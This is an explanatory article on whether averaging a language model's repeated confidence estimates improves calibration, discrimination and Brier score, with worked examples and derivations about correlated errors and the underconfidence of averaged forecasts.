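# Does averaging a language model's repeated confidence estimates improve calibration?

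## Repeated confidence estimates and how calibration is measured

Verbalized confidence is the probability, such as 85%, that a language model gives in its reply for its answer being right. The figure can change when someone asks again, and an obvious response is to ask several times and take the average. Suppose a model gets the question "Which country has the most time zones?" in five fresh sessions, each time with a request for an answer and a confidence. The replies are France at 90%, France at 95%, Russia at 80%, France at 85% and France at 90%. France is right, because of its overseas territories. The mean of the five figures is 88%. A user wants to know whether that mean is a better guide than the figure from a single reply.

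Asking models for such figures is a recent practice. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to add phrases like "90% confidence" to its answers. They called this "verbalized probability" to distinguish it from the probabilities that a model computes internally for each next piece of text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can't see those internal probabilities in many commercial models. Anyone can still ask for a figure in words.

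The 88% mean is flawed because one of the five figures is confidence in Russia. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require a confidence score and its "correct" or "incorrect" label to refer to the same answer, and the plain mean breaks that rule. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, average only the figures given with the majority answer, which here gives 90%. Xiong and colleagues divide the total confidence in the chosen answer by the total confidence in all the answers, which gives 360/440, or 82%. The agreement share (also called self-consistency) is the fraction of replies that give the same answer. It doesn't use the stated figures and comes to 80%. The "averaged confidence" of these five replies could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on the method. This problem doesn't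 arise when the question is whether an event will happen, because every reply then gives a probability for the same event.

### Three ways of asking again

The time-zone example uses full re-answering, in which the model is given the whole question again and may change both its answer and its confidence. Del and colleagues use a version in which each sample is a complete run with its own reasoning, answer and confidence figure. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words, and so how much the runs can differ.

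Fixed-answer re-asking keeps one answer and repeats only the question of how likely it is to be right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They paired each question with the model's original answer and worded the confidence question in two new ways. One asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and the other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Because the answer is fixed, differences between the estimates cannot come from a change in the answer. They also had each model answer every question three more times from scratch, and used those replies separately to measure agreement.

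In fixed-answer re-asking, the model has to see the answer it is rating. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) presents a question "together with an answer you previously provided" and asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with no reasoning. Studies differ in how much else they show the model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ask for the confidence in a second round of the same conversation, and in one variant the model can still see its earlier reasoning. Xiong and colleagues open an independent chat that contains the question and a "possible answer". If the model sees the same faulty reasoning on every repeat, the fault can affect every estimate in the average.

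A shortcut is to request several estimates in one reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives a full example. The prompt describes Tomasz, who is 34, hikes nearly every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. It then asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model must give five probabilities, each with a weight for how likely that estimate is, and the weights must sum to 1. It returned 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, while the model gave 2% in a separate call that asked for a single figure.

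Jhang warns that these five figures are not independent samples, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones already in its context. Their ascending order hints at this too, because five separate attempts that gave five different numbers would come out in that order only once in 120 times. The list looks more like a range around one guess. Tian and colleagues use another format, which asks for several different answers in one reply, each with its own probability. The mean of those probabilities does not measure confidence in any one answer.

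Psychologists have long studied what happens when one person estimates the same quantity more than once and the estimates are averaged, a method they call "the crowd within". Whether the estimates come from a person or a model, the hope is that averaging them will work as it does across a real crowd. According to Douven (2026) in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, forecasters' errors in a real crowd are partly independent and cancel, while the signal they share remains. Averaging does not remove shared errors, however, and repeated replies from a single model have much in common.

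### Calibration

Nobody can check a confidence of 80% against one answer, which is simply right or wrong. The check needs many answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with *c* for the stated confidence, calibration is perfect when

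$$P(\text{right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% group, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such a table into one number. It sorts the answers into groups, or "bins", of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, counting each bin by its size:

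$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in bin *b*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence on five, of which it gets four right, and 60% on the other five, of which it gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points (90 against 80) and 20 points (60 against 40), so the ECE is 0.15.

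This model is overconfident, meaning that its mean confidence (75%) is higher than its accuracy (60%). The 15-point difference equals the ECE here because both bins err in the same direction. If the fifth answer at 90% had also been right, that bin would have been underconfident by 10 points and the overall difference would have shrunk to 5 points, but the ECE would still have been 0.15. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows the direction of the overall error, but opposite errors cancel. ECE avoids this by adding up the size of each bin's error, so it doesn't show direction.

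ECE also depends on the evaluator's choice of bins. Suppose another model states 52% whenever it is right and 51% whenever it is wrong, and is right on six questions out of ten. With one bin from 50 to 60%, its ECE is 0.08. With a separate bin for each stated value, its ECE is 0.49. This is a practical problem for averaging, which turns a few round numbers into many intermediate ones that may fall into different bins. The definition of ECE also varies slightly. Tian and colleagues average the squared gaps, which would give 0.025 instead of 0.15 in the earlier ten-question example.

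Small samples inflate the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on five independent questions, its accuracy on them can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and its expected ECE is 0.13. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) accounts for this by simulating each answer as right or wrong according to its stated confidence, computing the ECE, and repeating the process 300 times. A measured ECE counts as evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. The ten-question example here only illustrates the arithmetic, and by this standard it would not show that a real model is miscalibrated.

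### Discrimination

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence estimates don't help identify its mistakes. If it is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones. Tian and colleagues note the simplest case, a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this failure "bucket collapse" because all the confidence estimates fall into one bin.

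What the constant figure lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers used. Psychologists say resolution. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and it has a much simpler meaning than its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC, in the explanation that *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives, is how often you would win. A tie counts as half a win:

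$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the ten-question example, the six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half a point, the score is 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

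AUROC depends only on how a model's stated confidence ranks its right answers against its wrong ones. A model that states 52% when right and 51% when wrong scores a perfect 1, even though someone who took those figures at face value would trust its right answers barely more than its wrong ones. Del and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration measures because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and they wanted to know whether it still carried information.

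### Total error

The Brier score covers both properties at once. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts while working at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common for yes-or-no outcomes, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

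$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors of the ten answers in the example add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

The score rewards honesty. If an answer really has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected cost is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is out of the model's hands, and the first vanishes only when *p* equals *q*. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score over a whole set of forecasts in a similar way, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the split to language models:

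$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration (Murphy's "reliability") is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each stated value. Resolution is the mean squared gap between accuracy at each stated value and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the error rate. For the ten answers, this gives 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240, which is the same 0.225. The table compares that model with two others that give the same ten answers and differ only in the confidence they state.

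| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on the other five | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40% on the same two groups | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The overconfident model has the worst ECE of the three but still beats the constant one on the Brier score, because its confidence figures help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration turns the first row into the second by adjusting the stated probabilities with a rule fitted to questions whose answers are known. This removes the calibration error without changing how the answers rank by confidence. No such rule could help the model in the last row, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

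### Why "does averaging help?" is three questions

Averaging can improve one of these properties without changing another. Suppose fixed-answer re-asking collects two rounds of confidence estimates for two answers, one right and one wrong. In the first round, the model states 95% for the right answer and 70% for the wrong one. In the second, it states 75% and 80%, so the wrong answer comes out ahead. The averages are 85% and 75%, which puts the right answer ahead again.

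Averaging restored the correct order: AUROC was 1 in one round and 0 in the other, and it is 1 for the averages. Total error fell slightly, from a mean Brier score of 0.299 over the two rounds to 0.293. Overconfidence did not improve. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 32.5 points in the first round and 27.5 in the second, and it exceeds accuracy by 30 points after averaging. This gap is always the average of the gaps in the two rounds, because the answers, and therefore their accuracy, are fixed. ECE can change more than this gap because averaging can regroup the answers. Full re-answering allows further changes, because a majority vote can change the answer and therefore the accuracy.

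Which measure matters depends on how the confidence estimates will be used. Someone who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human checker needs discrimination, and the scale of the figures is irrelevant. Someone who acts on the figures directly needs calibration. For example, if accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, a rule set out by Silva Filho and colleagues implies that the best policy is to accept only answers above 80%. That policy fails if answers at "80%" are right 60% of the time. The Brier score suits a user who needs some of both, but the user can't tell from a lower score which of the two has improved. An experiment that reports only one of the three measures therefore leaves the other two unknown.

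## How much averaging can remove when errors are correlated

How much averaging helps depends on what share of a model's error changes from one sample to the next. Suppose a model puts the chance of a rail strike next month at 80%, 90%, 70% and 80% in four separate sessions, when the best estimate from the same information would have been 60%. Averaging the four figures removes the scatter but leaves an estimate of 80%, which is still 20 points too high.

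### Shared error and sampling noise

Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the ideal probability for question *j*, the one that makes the best use of the information the model has. The confidence that the model states in sample *k* is then

$$c_{jk} = q_j + b_j + u_{jk}$$

Here *b<sub>j</sub>* is the shared error, which every sample on that question has in common, and *u<sub>jk</sub>* is sampling noise, which averages zero over many repeats of the question. The mean of *n* samples has the error

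$$\bar{c}_j - q_j = b_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_{jk}$$

To get the mean squared error, square this and average over questions and samples. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero on every question. The square of the shared error averages to *μ*² + *σ<sub>b</sub>*², where *μ* is the mean bias (the average of *b<sub>j</sub>* over all questions) and *σ<sub>b</sub>*² is the variance of *b<sub>j</sub>* from question to question. The noise contributes its own variance divided by *n*, provided the samples on a question are independent draws. So

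$$\text{MSE}_n = \mu^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

where *σ*² = *σ<sub>b</sub>*² + *σ<sub>u</sub>*² is the total error variance and *r* = *σ<sub>b</sub>*²/*σ*² is the error correlation. Nothing here requires bell-shaped errors. The noise may also be larger on some questions than on others, in which case *σ<sub>u</sub>*² is its average variance.

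If a model has no mean bias, a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.20 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.8. One sample has a root mean squared error of √0.05, or 0.224, and the mean of ten samples has an error of √0.041, or 0.202. Using ten samples instead of one therefore reduces the error by less than a tenth. If the model is also 15 percentage points too confident on average, the error falls from 0.269 to 0.252, which is a smaller proportional reduction.

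Switching from the mean to the median doesn't remove shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that shared error passes unchanged through any rule whose result shifts by the same amount as its inputs. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all such rules, so adding ten points to every sample adds ten points to the result.

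The mean bias is easier to remove than the rest of the shared error, because one can measure it on questions with known answers and subtract it. But if a model states 80% on two questions, and 80% is too high for one and too low for the other, no rule that uses only the stated figure can correct both. Fortuna and Bertalanič encountered this limit with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions and split the errors, measured in orders of magnitude, in the same way as above. A linear correction fitted to questions with known answers removed the overall bias but left the question-by-question component unchanged.

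### Effective sample size

Another way to express the limit is to ask how many independent estimates would do as well as the *n* correlated ones. Imagine *m* forecasters with the same mean bias and the same total variance as the model, but with unrelated errors on each question. Their average has a mean squared error of *μ*² + *σ*²/*m*. Setting that equal to MSE<sub>*n*</sub> and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size:

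$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

When *r* is 0.8, ten samples are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. As *n* grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/*r*, or 1.25.

| Samples averaged | Effective sample size (*r* = 0.8) | Root mean squared error | The same if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.212 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.205 | 0.100 |
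| 10 | 1.22 | 0.202 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 1.25 | 0.200 | 0 |

Survey statisticians have long used this formula because members of one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing all of them yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for a decision maker who consults several advisers, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that *m* dependent experts who state probabilities are worth *k* independent ones, where *k* is at most *m*.

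In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the household formula to repeated samples from a language model and calculate how quickly the benefit of additional samples shrinks. The second sample adds (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of an independent one, which is 0.11 when the error correlation *r* is 0.8. The effective sample size reaches half its ceiling at *n* = (1 − *r*)/*r*. With a low correlation of 0.1, the ceiling is ten, and nine samples are already worth five independent ones. If the correlation varies between pairs of samples, the formula still holds with *r* as the average over all pairs.

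Measured correlations tend to be high. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether a response to a reasoning problem agreed with the reference answer. On the set of problems where half the responses were right, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. These were yes-or-no verdicts rather than stated probabilities, so the figures don't transfer directly to verbalized confidence. In the Fermi experiment, the median correlation was 0.906. Pooling thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, whereas thirty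 answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, that highly correlated predictions limit the value of further forecasts from the same or similar models.

A ceiling of this kind also turns up when people are the ones answering. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, start from a general fact about estimates of a single quantity: their mean squared error equals their variance plus the squared distance between their mean and the truth. They call that second part the population bias. If the estimates are independent draws, the average of *T* of them has an expected squared error of

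$$\frac{\text{variance}}{T} + \text{population bias}$$

Rauhut and Lorenz apply this once to a crowd of different people and once to the repeated estimates of one person. Both curves fall and flatten out, but the person's curve flattens at that person's own bias, which is usually much larger than the crowd's. To find how many people one person could replace by answering for ever, they look for the point on the crowd's curve that has the same error:

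$$T^*_\infty = \frac{\text{variance of the crowd}}{\text{bias of one person} - \text{bias of the crowd}}$$

In their data, with errors on a logarithmic scale, this was 3.95/(3.11 − 0.02), or 1.28 people. This is the ceiling 1/*r* again, because the denominator is the variation between people that remains however many times each person answers, and its share of the total, 0.78, serves as the error correlation *r*.

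The psychologists Vul and Pashler had earlier proposed that each further guess from the same person is worth a fixed fraction of a guess from somebody else. Their proposal has no such ceiling, because enough guesses would eventually match any crowd. Rauhut and Lorenz estimated that fraction from their own data and found that it fell from 0.10 when they averaged two guesses to 0.05 when they averaged five. The effective-sample-size formula predicts a similar decline, from 0.12 to 0.05, when *r* is 0.78.

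### Independent draws with correlated errors

Five fresh sessions with the same prompt share no memory, and the model chooses its words at random in each, so the samples are independent *given the question*. Their errors are still correlated across questions, because samples on the same question share an offset. Suppose the strike forecasts centre on 80% where 60% would be ideal, and forecasts for some election centre on 25% where 40% would be ideal. A first strike sample of 85% is no reason to expect the second to be above 80% as well, but both strike samples are likely to be too high and both election samples too low. The error correlation *r* measures this tendency to err in the same direction, which averaging doesn't remove.

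When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the mean for the question and run, the errors of two answers correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model, as independent sampling should produce. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. The independence depends on a constant prompt. Some runs used a revised prompt, and when the researchers subtracted only the mean for the question, answers from the same run correlated at up to 0.65 in one model because they shared the effect of their prompt.

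Bay and Yearick report a similar contrast for whether answers to mathematics problems are right. Rerunning a model in a new session hardly changed its success rate on a given problem (a correlation of 0.0007), while differences in difficulty between problems produced correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. They conclude that ten thousand attempts at one problem provide about as much information about a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark as two independent attempts. Those ten thousand attempts give a very precise estimate of the success rate on that one problem, but the uncertainty about other problems remains.

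Two runs' raw estimates can be highly correlated even when their errors are not. Suppose a model has no shared error, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the ideal probabilities vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimates from two runs will have a correlation of 0.0625/0.0725, or 0.86, because some events are likelier than others. The error correlation is still zero, so averaging ten runs would cut the root mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.03. If we add a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.20, unrelated to the ideal probabilities, the raw correlation rises only to 0.91, while the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. The raw correlation therefore hardly helps distinguish a model that gains a lot from averaging from one that gains little.

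Studies of human experts report many raw correlations of this kind. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. In other studies, economic forecasters' predictions correlated at 0.82 to 0.96. In Broomell and Budescu's model, unbiased judges still agree closely because they base their opinions on the same cues, so some of their agreement reflects knowledge. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for right and wrong responses, which kept real differences between the two groups out of their figures.

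Researchers cannot observe the ideal probability, so they compare a forecast with the outcome, which is 1 or 0. This adds the unpredictability of the event to the shared error. In the example with *r* = 0.8, if *q*(1 − *q*), the expected Brier score of an ideal forecaster, averages 0.15, then the expected Brier score is 0.200 for one sample and 0.191 for the mean of ten. The error correlation is 0.95 when measured against outcomes, instead of 0.8. Averaging reduces the expected squared error by 0.009 whether the error is measured against the ideal probability or the outcome.

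### The Brier identity

That saving has an exact counterpart in any finite set of samples, with no assumptions about independence. Let *c*₁ to *c<sub>n</sub>* be the probabilities stated for one event, *m* their mean and *y* the outcome. Then

$$(m-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(c_k-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(c_k-m)^2$$

In words, the Brier score of the average equals the average Brier score minus the variance of the samples. To prove it, write each error *c<sub>k</sub>* − *y* as (*c<sub>k</sub>* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*) and square it:

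$$(c_k-y)^2 = (c_k-m)^2 + 2(c_k-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2$$

Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Moving the variance to the other side then gives the identity.

Three forecasts of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for an event that happened have squared errors of 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.0667. Their mean, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.04, so averaging the forecasts reduces the error by 0.0267, which is their variance. The reduction doesn't depend on the outcome. If the event had not happened, averaging would have reduced the error from 0.6667 to 0.64, which is also 0.0267.

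Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used the variance term to measure disagreement among neural networks trained for the same task, and called it the ambiguity. Calculating it requires no correct answers, so for repeated confidence estimates we can calculate from the samples alone how much averaging improves on a typical one. The remaining error can't be measured until the correct answers are known. With independent samples, the expected gain is *σ<sub>u</sub>*²(1 − 1/*n*), which never exceeds the variance of the noise. For ten samples in the earlier example, the gain is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, as before.

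The identity guarantees that the average scores no worse than a randomly picked sample does on average, and strictly better unless all the samples are equal. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) justifies averaging forecasts with an equivalent inequality, and its example shows that averaging can help even a forecaster who knows nothing. A forecaster who says 0% or 100% with equal probability has an expected score of 0.5. One who always says 50%, the average of the two, scores 0.25, which is half the error.

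The guarantee applies only if all the figures refer to the same outcome, so it doesn't cover an average that includes a figure for a different outcome, such as the confidence in Russia in the time-zone example.

A large gain isn't a sign of a good average, either. If the three forecasts had been 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average score would have been 0.0467 and the gain only 0.0067, but the mean would still have been 0.8 and its score still 0.04. The wider spread of the original forecasts made them worse individually and left their average exactly as good. Douven warns against confusing two meanings of "diversity": the spread of the predictions, which is the variance term in the identity, and a low correlation between errors, which allows the average itself to improve.

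The average doesn't have to beat the best sample either. In the example, the forecast of 1.0 had a perfect score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes a real case in which a forecasting system made five separate attempts to predict whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lowest, 0.28, came from the only attempt in which the system worked out that the site used static map images, which someone would have to redraw. The name didn't appear in time. The average scored 0.32, a little better than the typical attempt at about 0.36 but far worse than the best one at 0.08, and also worse than a forecast of 50%. Averaging mostly preserved the error because the other four attempts had all missed the same fact.

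The identity doesn't guarantee better calibration, because averaging can lower the Brier score while making calibration worse if it improves discrimination enough.

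## Why averaging can cure overconfidence or cause underconfidence

Averaging can move stated confidence towards or away from the right level, depending on why the samples differ. They may differ because of random noise, when the same evidence leads to a slightly different number each time, or because each sample rests on different evidence. The numbers can look the same in both cases, but they should be combined differently.

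### Same evidence or different evidence

Suppose an event is as likely to happen as not, and a forecaster has a clue that points the right way 80% of the time. If the clue points towards the event, the forecaster should say 80%. A second forecaster also says 80%. If both saw the same clue, the second opinion adds nothing and 80% is still right. If the second forecaster had a separate clue, equally reliable and with independent errors, then the two clues are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree, so one of these must have happened, and the event has a probability of

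$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} = 0.94$$

The average is 80% in both situations. With separate clues, that is 14 points too low.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a similar example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it come up heads. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which answer is right.

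When separate clues disagree, the forecasts are 80% and 20%. The clues cancel out, so the average of 50% is correct. The table covers all cases for the two 80% clues.

| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Average of two with the same clue | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Average of two with separate clues | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.131 |
| Best combination of two separate clues | 0 | 0.90 | 0.118 |

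Averaging the separate clues improves both discrimination and the Brier score, but it spoils a calibration that was perfect.

In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) derived two predictions from a mathematical model of how people judge, and tested both on people. If the estimates are independent once the outcome is known, their average should be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates events that happen from events that don't. If the estimates depend on one another and differ only by independent errors, their average may be well calibrated. According to Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, averaging improves discrimination at the expense of calibration when the estimates draw on distinct sources of knowledge, and improves only calibration when they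 draw on shared sources.

The prediction about diagnostic averages comes from a theorem that Wallsten and colleagues published in 1997. *Averaging probability judgments* (Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten, 2001) summarises it: the average becomes perfectly diagnostic as the number of estimates grows without limit, provided each pair is independent given the outcome. But a perfectly diagnostic average can still be badly calibrated, as the 80% clues show. With a very large number of separate clues, 80% of the forecasters will say 80% before an event that happens, and the other 20% will say 20%, so the average is 68%. Before an event that doesn't happen, it is 32%. These averages separate the two kinds of event perfectly, yet someone who took 68% at face value would be far too unsure about events that always happen. In simulations, Johnson and colleagues found that violations of independence changed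 how fast the average approached perfect discrimination, but the eventual result was fairly robust.

Forecasts from fresh sessions with the same prompt are independent given the question, but they don't meet the stronger condition of independence given the outcome. Even among strikes that do take place, a first forecast of 85% makes a high second forecast more likely, because it suggests that the model generally expects that strike. Repeated samples are therefore more like noisy readings of one clue than a crowd with separate clues, unless the model finds different facts in different attempts.

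*Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, by Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, distinguishes "generated" estimates, which are noisy readings of one underlying value, from "interpreted" estimates, which come from looking at different features of a problem. In one of its examples, an outcome is good if at least three of five features are present, and each feature has an even chance of being present. Three forecasters each look at a different feature. Two find theirs present and give a good outcome a probability of 11/16, or 69%. The third finds it absent and says 5/16, or 31%. Someone who knew all three findings would give a probability of 75%, because the outcome is good if either of the two remaining features is present. This is higher than any of the three forecasts, so no average of them can reach it. For generated estimates, the paper shows that the best combined forecast lies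 within the range of the individual ones, although it isn't always the plain mean.

### How noise alone looks like overconfidence

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) traces two seemingly contradictory findings about human judgment to random error. People seemed too cautious when researchers grouped events by objective probability and looked at the probabilities people stated, but overconfident when researchers grouped answers by stated probability and checked how many were right. In the paper's model, a person has a well-calibrated private judgment, but noise distorts the figure they report.

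Noise can create overconfidence. Suppose a judge's private judgment is calibrated, and is 60% on half of the questions and 80% on the other half. The judge states a figure 10 points above or below that judgment, with equal probability. A stated 90% must come from a judgment of 80%, so those answers are right 80% of the time. A stated 50% must come from a judgment of 60%, so those answers are right 60% of the time. Answers stated at 70% are an equal mix of the two and are right 70% of the time. The judge looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, although mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

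The apparent caution can arise because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a judge's private judgment is an accurate 98%, and the error in stating it is −10, 0 or +10 points with equal probability. The judge can't state 108%, so the stated confidence is 88%, 98% or 100%, which averages about 95%. The judge therefore looks underconfident when events are grouped by their true probability, but overconfident on the answers stated with 100% confidence, because 2% of those are wrong.

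Averaging works well against this kind of overconfidence. In the example with judgments of 60% and 80%, a single figure falls in one of the misleading groups (50% or 90%) on half of the questions. The average of two figures does so on only a quarter of them, and the average of many settles at the correct 60% or 80%. Averaging also improves discrimination slightly, raising AUROC from 0.59 for one figure to 0.62 for the average of many, because it separates 60% and 80% judgments that noise had turned into the same stated 70%. Litvinova and colleagues' summary says that averaging shared knowledge improves only calibration, but it can also improve discrimination when the noise is large enough to disturb the ranking.

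Averaging is of limited use against overconfidence in its more usual sense, a mean confidence above accuracy. Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence as an artefact of random error seem to mean something different by the word from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. The objection matters for language models too, because a model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time has a mean confidence above its accuracy, unlike the noisy judge in the example.

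### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

The example of the two clues illustrates a general theorem, which Ranjan and Gneiting published in 2010 for forecasts of yes-or-no events: an average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ is never calibrated itself. The proof is short. Let *c* be a stated probability, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and E the average over many questions. If *c* is calibrated, the event happens in a share *c* of the cases where the forecaster states *c*, so E[*cy*] = E[*c*²]. Now take *n* calibrated forecasts *c*₁ to *c<sub>n</sub>* of the same event, and let *c̄* be their mean. Then

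$$E[\bar{c}\,y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}E[c_k\,y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}E[c_k^2] > E[\bar{c}^2]$$

The last step holds because squaring is convex, so the mean of the squares of several numbers is larger than the square of their mean, unless the numbers are all equal. If *c̄* were calibrated, E[*c̄y*] would equal E[*c̄*²]. It doesn't, so *c̄* isn't calibrated.

The inequality also implies that the average is underconfident. The mean of each calibrated forecast equals the overall frequency of the event, so the mean of *c̄* does too. E[*c̄y*] can then exceed E[*c̄*²] only if events tend to happen more often than *c̄* implies when *c̄* is high, and less often when it is low.

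The proof holds regardless of who makes the forecasts or why they differ. So if a language model's single replies were perfectly calibrated but varied between samples, averaging them would make calibration worse. Averaging helps the noisy judge because the judge's single estimates are not calibrated.

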